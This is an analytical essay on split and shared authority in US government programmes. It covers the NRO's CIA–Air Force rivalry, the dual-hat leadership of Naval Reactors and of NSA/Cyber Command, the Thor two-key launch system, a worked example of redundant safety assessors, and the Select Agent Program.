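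That autumn McCone proposed that he and McNamara form a planning group above the director. A declassified draft, *Agreement Between Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence* (Department of Defense and CIA), gives such a group the power to make "final determinations" on the programme. Charyk objected to related clauses that would have weakened his control over the budget, though not to the group itself, and the plan went no further.

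In June 1962, within weeks of the signing, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, advised Kennedy that the documents could not support an efficient organisation once the "present experienced and distinguished group" moved on. Bissell had already left, and Charyk resigned in February 1963 to join a satellite communications company.

### March 1963: a stronger director on paper

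Charyk spent his last week in office revising a new charter that the CIA had drafted. He wanted it to state plainly that the director ran the programme. Gilpatric and McCone signed the charter, with some late changes, on 13 March 1963. Brockway McMillan, another Under Secretary of the Air Force, became director.

This agreement was meant to give the director the authority he lacked. It made the NRO an operating agency of the Defense Department and named the Secretary of Defense as executive agent, the official who runs a programme on behalf of all the participants. The director could now assign any task to either agency and withdraw it. He prepared the budget for the entire programme, but the CIA still budgeted for the tasks he gave it and kept the secret contracts. A deputy director, whom both sides expected to come from the CIA, was directly below him in the chain of command.

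The charter left tasking and operations unsettled. It dropped the rule that let McNamara and McCone decide who controlled each satellite, without replacing it. Charyk's draft had made the director responsible for "development and operation" of the programme, but the signed version left out "operation". As executive agent, the Secretary of Defense appeared to have the last word in disputes, but Haines points out that the agreement also described the programme as jointly managed by the Secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence, and McCone relied on that reading.

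Scoville became deputy director and stayed at CIA headquarters, as he had throughout 1962. Within weeks, Colonel Jack Ledford, who managed the CIA's satellites, declined to follow an order from McMillan until he received "definitive instructions". The charter placed Ledford under McMillan, but his career and daily orders came from the CIA.

### The M-2 camera, from proposal to cancellation

In March 1962, the CIA and Itek, the company that made Corona's camera, proposed a larger camera called M-2. It was supposed to cover wide areas while showing details four to five feet across, compared with Corona's average of about 17 feet at the time. The CIA expected to manage M-2 as it managed Corona. A successful M-2 would have given the agency a leading role for years and weakened the case for the Air Force's Gambit.

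One of the strongest technical objections to the CIA's proposal came from Kiefer, by then a technical analyst at the agency, who studied the plan with Lieutenant Colonel Howard, an NRO officer. They calculated that improvements to the existing Corona could bring its average resolution down to about ten feet, and that M-2 would probably reach eight at best. Kiefer added that four to five feet required a precision that no system built on Corona's mechanics had come close to sustaining.

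Charyk asked Itek whether it could improve Corona instead, and in January 1963 the company was optimistic. Scoville took more than a month to answer Charyk's letter about the idea, then said a redesign did not seem warranted. By the time McMillan took over, the decision had become a test of whether the NRO's director could choose which satellites the country built. His staff agreed in May that M-2 was feasible, though a bigger change than Itek claimed, but they could not agree on what kind of satellite they wanted.

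McCone had meanwhile asked a panel of scientists under Edward Purcell to consider future satellites. Its members had long experience with reconnaissance, and several had advised both agencies. In June 1963 they concluded that wide coverage and fine detail were becoming harder to combine in one camera, and that trying would waste resources. They recommended raising Corona's average quality first. In July McMillan ordered Itek to stop work on M-2, and the Air Force's satellite chief in Los Angeles, General Robert Greer, suggested spending the remaining money on Corona.

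The March charter had given McMillan the power to make this decision. The decision probably held because of the panel, which McCone had convened himself and could hardly call a tool of the Air Force. However, the panel's report dealt with only one camera and left open which agency would build Corona's successor.

### McMillan and Wheelon

Scoville resigned in June 1963, after a dispute over whether the CIA had permission to develop a separate covert satellite. Albert Wheelon took over his work at the CIA. McCone made Kiefer deputy director of the NRO, and Kiefer moved into the Pentagon. Wheelon at first had no official role in the NRO, but Ledford reported to him inside the CIA. Wheelon and McMillan already disliked each other. McMillan had once publicly challenged one of Wheelon's scientific papers and afterward thought him dishonest.

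In August, Greer and Ledford met to plan a new high-resolution satellite. Greer recorded that they fully agreed his office would direct the work and the CIA would handle contracts and security. Eight days later, Ledford sent a private message saying that pressure within the CIA obliged him to deny the agreement. That same week, McCone told Gilpatric that he had expected the NRO to coordinate existing work rather than run it. In September, McCone conceded that the NRO was operating exactly as the charter prescribed.

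The main fight was over Corona. On 28 October 1963 McMillan sent McCone a plan to consolidate the programme's management under Greer. McCone rejected it in December. According to McMillan's record of their meeting, McCone threatened to "liquidate the NRO if necessary" to keep Corona out of the Air Force bureaucracy. Wheelon, who had become the CIA's official monitor of the NRO in November, asked for a larger part in Corona's engineering and for authority to develop the next wide-area satellite.

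The CIA had good reasons to resist. Corona had been the only source of satellite photographs of the Soviet interior from 1960 to 1963, while the Air Force's Samos designs failed one after another. McMillan himself called Samos "ill considered, undisciplined, and poorly managed". The CIA was also used to quick contracts and small teams. Its officials suspected that Greer's engineers cared more about well-exposed film than about what it showed, and they were annoyed when he insisted on testing Gambit step by step before giving it a full load of missions. According to Haines, the CIA also worried about priorities, because the Air Force was more interested in tactical intelligence and whoever controlled the satellites could put its own targets first.

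McMillan's side replied that the CIA was claiming credit for a joint achievement. Perry estimated that the Air Force supplied roughly 80 per cent of Corona's people and other resources, and its officers had managed much of the development. The NRO's staff thought that one programme under one manager would be cheaper and more efficient. They also doubted that Corona still needed the CIA's secrecy, since a Honolulu newspaper had described the capsule in detail in September 1961. They saw satellites as a national service that no single intelligence agency should own.

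Eugene Fubini, a senior research official at the Pentagon, proposed a trade in January 1964. The CIA would develop the next wide-area satellite and hand it over after four or five successful flights. In return, the Air Force would take over routine management of Corona. McCone was interested, but McMillan refused because he did not want to promise an undefined project to people who had repeatedly ignored his instructions. He may have been right about their record, but the compromise he rejected would have recognised the NRO's claim to Corona.

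Cooperation then broke down at the working level. Lockheed received orders to ignore directions from Greer. The CIA refused security clearances to engineers whom McMillan had assigned to Corona. In June 1964 McMillan learned at a briefing that another contractor, Philco, was doing satellite studies for a customer it had orders not to name. The customer was the CIA, and McMillan wrote to McCone for the fifth time to ask for information about such studies. Kiefer, who had tried to work as the charter required, could no longer get appointments with his former CIA colleagues.

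The advisory board investigated again and reported to the White House in May 1964. It sided almost entirely with McMillan, recommending that the Secretary of Defense manage the programme and that the NRO's director answer only to the Secretary. It also recommended abolishing a joint technical board for Corona that could act only by unanimous vote. The Defence Department accepted all the recommendations, but President Johnson, who could have settled the dispute, never issued the directive that the board had asked for.

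McMillan won one part of the dispute. In June, with McCone's consent, he moved overall engineering for Corona from Lockheed to the Aerospace Corporation. The rest became part of a negotiation over a fourth charter.

### August 1965: the executive committee

According to Haines, relations became so bad that McCone and Cyrus Vance, Gilpatric's successor as Deputy Secretary of Defense, began to meet as an executive committee to decide how to spend the programme's money. McCone complained that he "never knew the first damn thing that was going on" with the NRO's budget. He wanted to move the office out of the Air Force secretary's department and put it directly under McNamara. McMillan complained that the CIA was hiding its programmes from him.

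McNamara often took McCone's side against the Air Force. Haines explains that McNamara needed his own view of Soviet strength when the services asked him for weapons, and that control of the photographs would have given the Air Force an advantage in arguing for its own weapons. The Defence Department therefore had two interests in the dispute, and the Secretary was a more neutral judge than his title would suggest.

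McCone resigned in April 1965. His successor, William Raborn, had an aide, John Bross, negotiate a new agreement along the lines McCone had proposed. Raborn and Vance signed it in August. It kept the NRO as a separate agency within the Defence Department, with the Secretary as executive agent. It also placed the NRO's director under a permanent executive committee made up of the Director of Central Intelligence, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the President's science adviser.

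This corrected the main fault of the 1963 text, which had given the director wide powers but gave the CIA's chief too little say over how the director used them. The heads of both agencies now decided on the national programmes together, above the level where McMillan and Wheelon had fought. The committee took over the kind of funding decisions McCone and Vance had begun making in their meetings. The agreement also recognised the right of the Director of Central Intelligence to set collection requirements in consultation with the US Intelligence Board, which represented the intelligence agencies. Haines does not describe new rules for contracts, but the CIA continued to develop its own satellites.

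The science adviser belonged to neither agency, so the committee had one member without a satellite programme to protect. The committee reported to the Secretary of Defense, who would presumably have settled any dispute its three members could not. Previously, only the President could settle disputes at that level, and he had shown no wish to take part.

Haines judges that the committee worked well and that the two agencies went on to build several satellites together. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the text of the agreement, because two of the main opponents left within months of the signing. McCone had already gone, and the NRO got a new director that autumn. Perry adds that by 1965 nobody questioned any longer whether the NRO would survive, which many of the earlier quarrels had really been about.

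The office came to value the arrangement. In a September 1974 memorandum, the NRO (1974) told a Pentagon official that it wanted to stay a streamlined organisation "reporting to a single boss, the ExCom". The ExCom had three members, but it gave the director one body to bring decisions to. Under the 1962 charter, he had needed the agreement of two men who met irregularly and sometimes disagreed.

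### Whether the rivalry was worth its cost

The 1965 agreement left the agencies' own satellite teams in place. In 1962 Charyk had sorted them into Program A for the Air Force's satellites, Program B for the CIA's and Program C for the Navy's, with a fourth programme for Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, describes the NRO as the "institutional home" for the agencies' programmes. The NRO reviewed proposals for new systems, set common security standards and arranged launches. The three satellite programmes lasted until a reorganisation in 1992.

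Haines thinks the competition did some good, because rivalry and a sense of national mission drove both the CIA and the Air Force to the limits of what was technically possible. He was the office's own historian, and its director wrote the foreword to his history, so he had little reason to dwell on waste. He also does not compare the results with what a single programme might have built.

Corona is the best evidence on his side. The Air Force had planned to send images down by radio, which was expensive and beyond the technology of the time. If Samos had been the only programme, the United States would have had no satellite photographs of the Soviet interior for several years, just after the loss of a U-2 in May 1960 had ended flights over the country. But Perry shows that the Air Force had considered the same rockets and cameras for an open programme, and that largely the same people would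 have built it. The United States benefited from having a second design, but it may not have needed a second agency to get one. A separate sponsor did, however, protect the design from the people who preferred Samos, and Bissell kept it going through ten failures.

The harm from split authority is easiest to see in 1963 and 1964. Contractors received contradictory orders, and the CIA paid for studies that the NRO's director could not see. McMillan set up a planning staff partly to counter the CIA's proposals. Perry also notes that as Corona aged, the CIA needed a new satellite to keep its role, which gave the NRO an incentive to block one, since that alone could strengthen its position. Each side could hurt the other by delaying something the country might need.

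Neither history gives a figure for what the quarrels cost. Haines remarks that people rarely asked about cost, because gathering intelligence on the Soviet Union had the highest national priority. Perry observes that Corona and Gambit kept returning good photographs throughout the worst quarrels, and that this did nothing to discourage the quarrelling. The damage would have shown sooner in a programme with less money or without two working satellites already in orbit. Outsiders could not test either view at the time, because the government did not admit that the NRO existed until 18 September 1992.

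## One official holding two posts

The United States uses dual-hat arrangements, in which one official holds two posts, for the reactors that power its submarines and aircraft carriers and for its military hackers. The CIA and the Defence Department instead chose co-directors for their spy satellites in 1961.

Suppose an intelligence agency has broken into a foreign army's computer network and is reading its messages. A military command wants to use the same access to shut the network down, which would probably expose the entry point and end the eavesdropping. If the two organisations have separate heads, each can take its case to the Secretary of Defense, and the argument may last for weeks. If one official heads both, that official can hear from both staffs and decide that afternoon. The Secretary may never learn that there was a disagreement, or that the losing side had a good case.

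When one official heads both organisations, coordination is quick, but neither has a separate head who can object to what the other is doing. Some checks remain, because each staff still has its own deputies and specialists, and the official may have two superiors who want different things. How well these checks work depends a good deal on who the official is and how easily someone can remove him.

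### Rickover's two jobs

The Navy could not develop a submarine reactor alone because the Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissionable material. The Commission had no ships. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineering officer, took charge of nuclear propulsion at the Navy's Bureau of Ships in 1948. Early the next year, the Commission also put him in charge of its naval reactors branch.

The Commission post gave him control of the reactor. He could direct the work of the Bettis and Knolls laboratories, which designed it, and draw on the Commission's research money. Through the Navy post he controlled the machinery around the reactor, dealt with the shipbuilders and had a say in who would run the plant at sea. When the Navy needed something from the Commission, he could write the request as a naval officer and approve it as a Commission official. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*,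 sailed under nuclear power in January 1955, less than six years after he took the second job.

Having two employers also made him hard to dismiss. Navy selection boards twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral in the early 1950s, which under Navy rules would have forced him to retire. Members of Congress who knew his work on atomic energy protested, and the Navy promoted him in 1953. He ran the programme until early 1982, when the Reagan administration declined to keep him on at age 82.

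By then the Commission no longer existed, and the Department of Energy had taken over its part of the work. The programme had to continue without the person it had been built around, as the spy satellite office had to after Bissell left.

### Executive Order 12344

President Reagan responded with an executive order that took effect on 1 February 1982. Its stated purpose was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the programme (Reagan Library, 1982). The order kept one unit in the Department of Energy and another in the Department of the Navy, and required the same person to head both.

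The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy each appoint the director for their own department, with the President's approval. The term is eight years, and neither secretary can shorten or extend it without the other's concurrence. The director may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired, but must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. An officer who gets the job is nominated for the rank of admiral, the same rank as the fleet commanders whose ships the director may have to keep in port.

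In the Navy, the director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's top officer. In the Department of Energy, the order made him a deputy assistant secretary who reported to the Secretary through the assistant secretary for nuclear energy. That is a modest position for an admiral, but on propulsion matters he can bypass the officials in between and go directly to either department's secretary.

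His responsibilities in the two departments are almost identical, running from research and design through construction, testing, refuelling and repair to the disposal of old plants. In the Energy Department he also directly supervises Bettis, Knolls, the prototype reactors on land and the facility that handles spent reactor cores. In both departments the order gives him "assistance and concurrence" in choosing, training and assigning the people who supervise, operate or maintain the reactors. An admiral who wants a particular officer in a submarine's engineering department needs the director's agreement.

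He is also responsible for reactor safety in both departments, where the order has him prescribe and enforce the standards. The same person therefore has to deliver working reactors and decide whether they are safe enough. In civilian industry this would be an obvious conflict of interest. To keep him honest, the order relies on his long term in office, his technical training, and his distance from the commanders who need the ships at sea. No comparable official can check his decisions the way he can check those commanders.

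The order has no rule for resolving contradictory instructions to the director from the two secretaries. Presumably the President would have to settle the conflict. The overlap in duties probably makes such conflicts rarer, because the director can usually find authority for the same action in either department.

A later President could have revoked an ordinary executive order, but Congress provided in the defence authorisation act for 1985 that this one stays in force "until changed by law". That rule remains in the version published by GovInfo. When Congress created the NNSA in 1999, it made the director one of the agency's deputy administrators. He now reports to the Secretary of Energy through the agency's head but keeps his direct access to the Secretary. According to OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, the deputy administrator holds all the responsibilities listed in the order. Counsel Stack's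 *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* shows that Congress moved the provision to another part of the U.S. Code on 18 December 2025 without changing its substance.

### How much of the safety record is due to the structure

The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* calls the office's responsibility for nuclear propulsion "total". The programme has long maintained that no reactor on an American warship has ever had an accident or released radioactivity that harmed people or the environment.

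The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 with 129 people aboard and *Scorpion* in 1968 with 99. It does not attribute either loss to a reactor accident, though in *Thresher*'s case that depends on a narrow definition of the term. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe had failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor probably then shut down, which left the submarine without the power to climb. The reactor's radiation harmed nobody, but the shutdown may well have contributed to the deaths.

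The claim also comes from the programme itself, which sets its own safety standards and handles its own public information. But a serious release of radioactivity in a foreign port would be hard to hide, so the absence of any known case over seven decades is some evidence for the claim.

The cause of this record is harder to establish. Rickover interviewed candidates for the nuclear fleet himself and rejected many. Crews trained on full-sized reactors ashore before they went to sea. The programme also had generous funding through most of the Cold War, when missile submarines were central to American nuclear strategy. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents in the same period, but the two navies differed in funding, training and design as well as organisation, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having one official hold both posts.

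The structure partly shapes selection and training, because the order gives the director a veto over personnel. But an office entirely inside the Navy could have had the same veto. The second post makes the laboratory that designs a reactor answer to the same person as the people responsible for its crews and repairs, so neither can blame the other for a fault.

The programme's high standards date from decades before the order, under Rickover, who was unusually demanding and had strong support in Congress. The order's effect is easier to see after he left. Six directors served between his departure and January 2024, an average of seven years each, and the programme's claim about its reactors still held. I would not expect giving one official two posts to produce the same result without the technical requirement and the long term of office.

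### The NSA and Cyber Command

US Cyber Command plans and carries out the American military's defensive and offensive operations in computer networks. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, ordered its creation in 2009, and it began work in 2010 at Fort Meade, Maryland, beside the NSA. The NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, also became the command's first commander. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* explains that the command was meant to use the NSA's people, infrastructure and expertise while it matured, and that the shared leadership was supposed to be temporary.

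The command has few forces of its own. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists four components that supply its forces, from the Army, Navy, Marines and Air Force. Like the head of the command, the commanders of these components each hold two posts.

The strongest argument for a single head is that spying on a network and attacking it both start with finding a weakness, getting in unnoticed and learning how the system works. The NSA had been doing this for years before Cyber Command existed. The Heritage Foundation's *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* notes that the command has relied heavily on the agency for staff, equipment and expertise. Under separate heads, the command would have to negotiate for that help or pay for its own version, and the two might interfere with each other's operations inside the same foreign network.

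General Joshua Rudd, who now holds both posts, argued for the arrangement in his 2026 statement to Congress for U.S. Cyber Command, describing it as a source of "unity of effort and unity of Command". At his nomination hearing that January, he had called it "a very effective construct" and promised to keep its performance under review. His view deserves some weight because he sees the secret work, but as a nominee for both jobs he was unlikely to tell senators that one person could not do them.

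Critics doubt that one person has enough time for both posts. Rudd's statement lists three roles for the NSA alone: supporting troops in combat, gathering intelligence for the whole government, and overseeing the security of the government's most sensitive networks. The same official also leads Cyber Command, a full military command. The NSA's new role in testing AI models adds to the workload.

A second objection is that an official with both jobs might favour attacking a network over listening to it, since a successful attack can win public credit and good intelligence work usually stays secret. An article in War on the Rocks, which argued for ending the arrangement, observed that some of the command's successes had made headlines while the NSA's had not. But a director who values his sources may instead forbid attacks that the military needs. Outsiders cannot tell which has happened more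 often, because the decisions are classified and neither organisation has a separate head who could complain to Congress when it loses out.

The Heritage paper adds that Cyber Command has grown and can now work more independently. So the original reason for the arrangement, that a young organisation needed an older one's help, has weakened since 2010. The operational argument has changed less, because attackers and eavesdroppers still want the same access.

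### The conditions Congress set

Some officials in the Obama administration wanted to separate the posts in 2016. The defence act for 2017, which President Obama signed that December, made this harder, although Magnuson, in *Roles, responsibilities of Cyber Command debated*, described it as calling for the dual-hat's end. The act also made Cyber Command a full combatant command, equal in standing to the commands that run American forces in the Middle East or Africa, but Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA elevates Cyber Command* (2016) noted that the dual-hat would stay "for now".

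Before the two posts can be split, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must jointly certify that the split would not pose unacceptable risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness. Senator John McCain championed the provision because, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, he did not want to act prematurely in an administration's last days.

Their assessment has to cover how far the command depends on the NSA and whether it could do its work alone. The act also set six conditions:

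1. Each organisation has the operational infrastructure its own missions need.
2. The command has robust systems and procedures for planning military cyber operations, carrying them out and keeping them from interfering with other work.
3. Its tools and weapons can achieve the effects required of them.
4. It can collect intelligence and prepare foreign networks for later operations.
5. It can train its people, test its tools and rehearse its missions.
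6. The Cyber Mission Force, the teams that do the work, has reached full operational capability.

The last condition was the easiest to judge, and the War on the Rocks article counted it among those already met. The article found others, such as the requirement for "robust" command systems, much harder to assess objectively. If a Secretary wants a split and argues that the systems are robust enough, a chairman who opposes it can always ask for further improvements.

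Obama signed the act but objected to what he called "unnecessary and bureaucratic administrative burdens and conditions" on ending the dual-hat arrangement, according to ExecutiveGov. He thought the two organisations should have separate leaders.

He had grounds for complaint. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is normally an adviser who cannot block a decision by the civilian Secretary, but this law requires his agreement on how the President organises an intelligence agency. Congress had carefully denied the military a veto over the civilian commission that made its bombs in 1946, yet seventy years later it gave the country's senior officer a veto over the leadership of the NSA. The 2016 test was also lopsided. It covered risks to Cyber Command's effectiveness, so a Secretary who believed that the arrangement was damaging the NSA's intelligence work could not end it on that ground alone.

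In 2022, six years after the conditions became law, Congress was still working out what a self-sufficient Cyber Command would own, which suggests the command was still far from independent. Counsel Stack's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* reproduces a provision from that year that set up offices inside the command to manage its own tools, sensors and control systems. The military services, which had been running those programmes, have until December 2027 to hand them over. The provision also named the NSA's Capabilities Directorate as a source of expert staff for the new offices and called for a review of which capabilities the command and the agency should share.

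### Attempts to end the arrangement

In December 2020, weeks before the end of President Trump's first term, acting Defence Secretary Christopher Miller's office sent General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, a proposal to split the posts. The law required Milley's certification, and he did not give it. The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command* reports that senior officers rebuffed the attempt. The rule that stopped Trump's officials was one McCain had written with Obama's departing officials in mind. The timing also helped, since Milley had only to wait until Trump's term ended in January.

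President Biden's Defence Secretary and Director of National Intelligence ordered a review in 2022. Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general who preceded Milley as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, led the small review group. It favoured keeping one leader for both organisations. Because the military and intelligence sides had commissioned the review together, neither could easily dismiss the conclusion. But the government kept the report secret, so the public learned the group's conclusion but not its reasons.

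Congress asked a similar question that December. It told the Defence Department to examine whether placing the two sets of duties with "a single individual" helped each organisation, as part of a wider study of cyber forces due by June 2024. It also asked whether NSA specialists should serve rotations in the Cyber Mission Force, which would let the two organisations share expertise even if they had separate heads.

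During the transition before Trump's second term, his advisers revived the idea of splitting the two posts. According to The Record, they dropped it informally in 2025 after senior national security officials concluded that it would take too much time and money.

In early April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who had led both the NSA and Cyber Command for about fourteen months. The administration gave no public explanation. It also removed the NSA's civilian deputy director, Wendy Noble. Lieutenant General William Hartman, the deputy commander of Cyber Command, became acting head of the NSA and Cyber Command. Because Haugh had held both posts, his dismissal left both organisations under a temporary leader from the military side.

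Soon afterwards, a senator opening a hearing with Hartman credited the "alignment under a single leader" with keeping cyber and intelligence operations closely integrated despite the sudden change, according to the transcript published by GovInfo. That may be true of daily operations, but if the posts had had separate heads, Haugh's dismissal from one would have left an experienced official in the other.

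In December 2025 Congress added another protection, a ban on using funds to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists it as section 1508. The Record quotes wording that protects the commander's "responsibilities, authorities, or organizational oversight" and reads it as effectively preserving the dual-hat. That reading is reasonable, but the quoted words do not mention the NSA, and an administration might argue that directing the agency was never one of the commander's responsibilities.

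### The position in late 2026

Hartman remained acting head for almost a year. The Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29 (ExecutiveGov, *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader*). Rudd, who came from special forces and had most recently been deputy commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, took over on 20 March. The NSA had lost nearly 2,000 staff since Trump's return, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026).

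By September Rudd was reorganising the NSA. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that he would replace its directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources said the aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. Rudd gave the agency thirty days to start, and a former official expected the centres to be fully working by January. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, also expected the work to begin in October.

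The plan gives the critics some support, since a soldier who commands cyber forces is reshaping a national intelligence agency around the needs of soldiers. But the NSA has long had a formal duty to support combat, and a director with only one post might have made the same changes. Matishak found it unclear how the reorganisation would affect the agency's relationship with Cyber Command. Paul Nakasone, who held both posts before Rudd, thought an overhaul was "probably needed" but warned that its success would depend on how well the agency carried it out, with many of its staff nearing retirement (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*).

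At the start of October Rudd still held both posts. That summer, Congress argued more about who should recruit and train cyber forces than about whether one official should hold both posts. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate cyber service under the Army, and *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (Novelly, 2026) reported its defeat in June. The National Academies were still studying the idea, according to MeriTalk's *Sutton*. Cyber Command has been building specialist career tracks under a plan announced in November 2025.

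A new service could weaken the case for the dual-hat by giving Cyber Command a steadier supply of trained people, but it would not settle who directs the NSA. The Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 would create an under secretary of defence for cyber, information and networks, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. That official would advise the Secretary on cyber matters and might offer him a second opinion on disputes that Rudd now settles.

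### When the official leaves

Haugh's dismissal required only the President's decision. The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy must both agree to remove the director of Naval Reactors before his term ends. The President appoints both secretaries and could order them to remove the director, or replace a secretary who refused. He would still need the cooperation of two officials in different departments, and either could make the dispute public.

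Congress made it difficult to separate the NSA from Cyber Command but did little to protect the person who leads both. At Naval Reactors, it protected both the joint structure and the director's term. A director can still leave early for a higher post, as Admiral John Richardson did in 2015, when he became Chief of Naval Operations after less than three years as director.

The choice of an official's successor matters as much as the official's departure. A new director of Naval Reactors must already know naval propulsion, so he will usually have spent his career under the programme's rules. That limits how much a President can change by replacing the director, and makes an outsider's fresh look at the programme less likely. Four officers held both the NSA and Cyber Command posts between 2010 and Haugh's dismissal, for less than four years each on average. Rudd, the next permanent appointee,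 came from a career in special forces and began to rebuild the NSA within six months.

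## Two authorities with matching powers

When two bodies have equal powers and separate heads, no single official can settle a dispute between them, as someone who headed both could. They need to agree in advance whether an action requires both of them or only one.

### Two keys for one missile

Between 1959 and 1963 the United States stationed 60 Thor nuclear missiles in Britain as a stopgap until its intercontinental missiles were ready. President Eisenhower and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, announced the plan in Bermuda in March 1957. The Federation of American Scientists dates the formal agreement to February 1958. According to SAC Museum's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor*, Royal Air Force crews operated the missiles and American personnel controlled the warheads, which never left US custody.

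A nuclear launch needed a British officer's key to start the launch sequence and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. Time described newspaper photographs that it said were supposed to reassure people. They showed a US Air Force major with the keys hanging from his neck, and the lock they fitted, on a switch marked "War and Peace".

Either government could prevent a nuclear launch by withholding its key, which made a mistaken or unauthorised launch less likely. But it also meant that a launch both governments wanted could fail if, for instance, one officer was dead or unsure of his orders. Even with joint consent required, the missiles were at a high state of readiness during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to Twigg and Scott (2000), who drew on archives and the testimony of RAF officers.

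The arrangement ended because the missiles were obsolete. The US Air Force had agreed to pay for maintenance for five years, after which Britain would have had to take over. *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile* records that in May 1962 the United States announced it would end its support in late 1964, and that the last squadrons closed in August 1963. Both governments accepted the rule for four years in peacetime, but they never had to decide whether to fire, so there is little evidence of how it would have worked in a war.

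### What two assessors catch and miss

The choice of rule matters just as much when two bodies judge whether something is safe to release. Suppose each body misses 20 per cent of the dangerous items and raises a false alarm over 10 per cent of the safe ones, and that their errors are independent.

If either body can stop a release, a dangerous item gets out only when both miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 per cent of the time. A safe item gets out only when neither body objects, which happens 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 per cent of the time, so the pair wrongly stops 19 per cent of safe items.

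If both bodies must object to stop a release, they catch a danger only when both notice it, which happens 0.80 × 0.80 = 64 per cent of the time, so they miss 36 per cent of dangers. But they stop a safe item only when both raise a false alarm, which has a 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent chance.

For 1,000 items, of which 100 are dangerous, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous items released (of 100) | Safe items stopped (of 900) |
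|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20 | 90 |
| Either body can stop a release | 4 | 171 |
| Both bodies must object | 36 | 9 |

Two bodies that can each veto an item block 16 more dangerous items and 81 more safe ones than a single body does, or about five extra safe items for every extra dangerous one. This may be worthwhile for a deadly virus but not for a food additive. The trade-off also depends on how common dangerous items are. If only 10 of the 1,000 items are dangerous, the pair blocks about 56 more safe items for each extra dangerous one.

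Two regulators with matching powers can be less protective than one if an applicant needs approval from only one of them and may try the second after the first refuses. The application then fails only if both refuse. Few governments would knowingly require two objections before stopping something dangerous, but they can create that requirement by accident.

### When two opinions count as one

The 4 per cent figure assumes that the two bodies make errors independently, which is rarely true of bodies that work closely together. Suppose both rely on the same laboratory report, and the report omits the sign of danger in 15 per cent of dangerous cases. Neither body can catch those cases. If each independently misses about 6 per cent of the rest, its overall miss rate is still about 20 per cent, so an auditor who tested each body separately would see no difference. But together they now miss slightly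 more than 15 per cent of dangerous cases instead of 4 per cent.

Deference has a similar effect. Suppose the second body examines items after the first and, half the time, accepts a clearance without checking the item itself. It then misses 60 per cent of the dangers that the first body missed, and the pair's joint miss rate triples to 12 per cent. The false alarm rate falls from 19 to 14.5 per cent. Applicants would see the two bodies as quicker and easier to work with, and the loss in safety would be hard to see until something went wrong.

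Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan described three ways this could backfire.

The first is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. Each new guard, for instance, is another insider who might help a thief. The second is social shirking, in which people work less carefully because they expect a colleague to catch what they miss. In the example above, if each body's miss rate rose from 20 to 45 per cent, the two together would miss just over 20 per cent, no better than one careful body. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected. A laboratory with two regulators might attempt an experiment it would have thought too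 dangerous with one.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that the argument is coherent, but the size of the effect depends on its inputs. Sagan was also writing about guards, who can steal or shoot, so common-mode error through an insider is probably a smaller worry with regulators who mostly read documents. Shirking seems more likely among them. Two bodies could reduce it if each collected some of its own evidence and wrote down its judgement before seeing the other's.

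### Two departments and one list of pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. Two agencies run it: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), in the agriculture department.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) traces the programme to 1996, when Congress told the health department to regulate transfers of dangerous agents after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, a second law extended the rules to possession and use and gave the agriculture department comparable authority over agents that threaten animals, plants and farm products.

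The two departments divide the pathogens by what they threaten. The CDC alone regulates those dangerous to people, such as the Ebola virus, and APHIS alone regulates those dangerous to animals or plants, such as the foot-and-mouth disease virus. Both agencies regulate overlap agents, which threaten both people and animals and include the anthrax bacterium. APHIS (2024) keeps separate lists for animals and for plants, in addition to the overlap list. The Federal Select Agent Program currently regulates 63 agents and toxins and reviews the list at least every two years.

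The departments use different criteria. The health secretary considers an agent's effect on people, how contagious it is, and whether treatments exist. The agriculture secretary also has to consider its effect on the production and marketability of farm products, so a pathogen can qualify because it would ruin exports. The two agencies therefore split authority over most agents and have matching powers only over the agents they both regulate.

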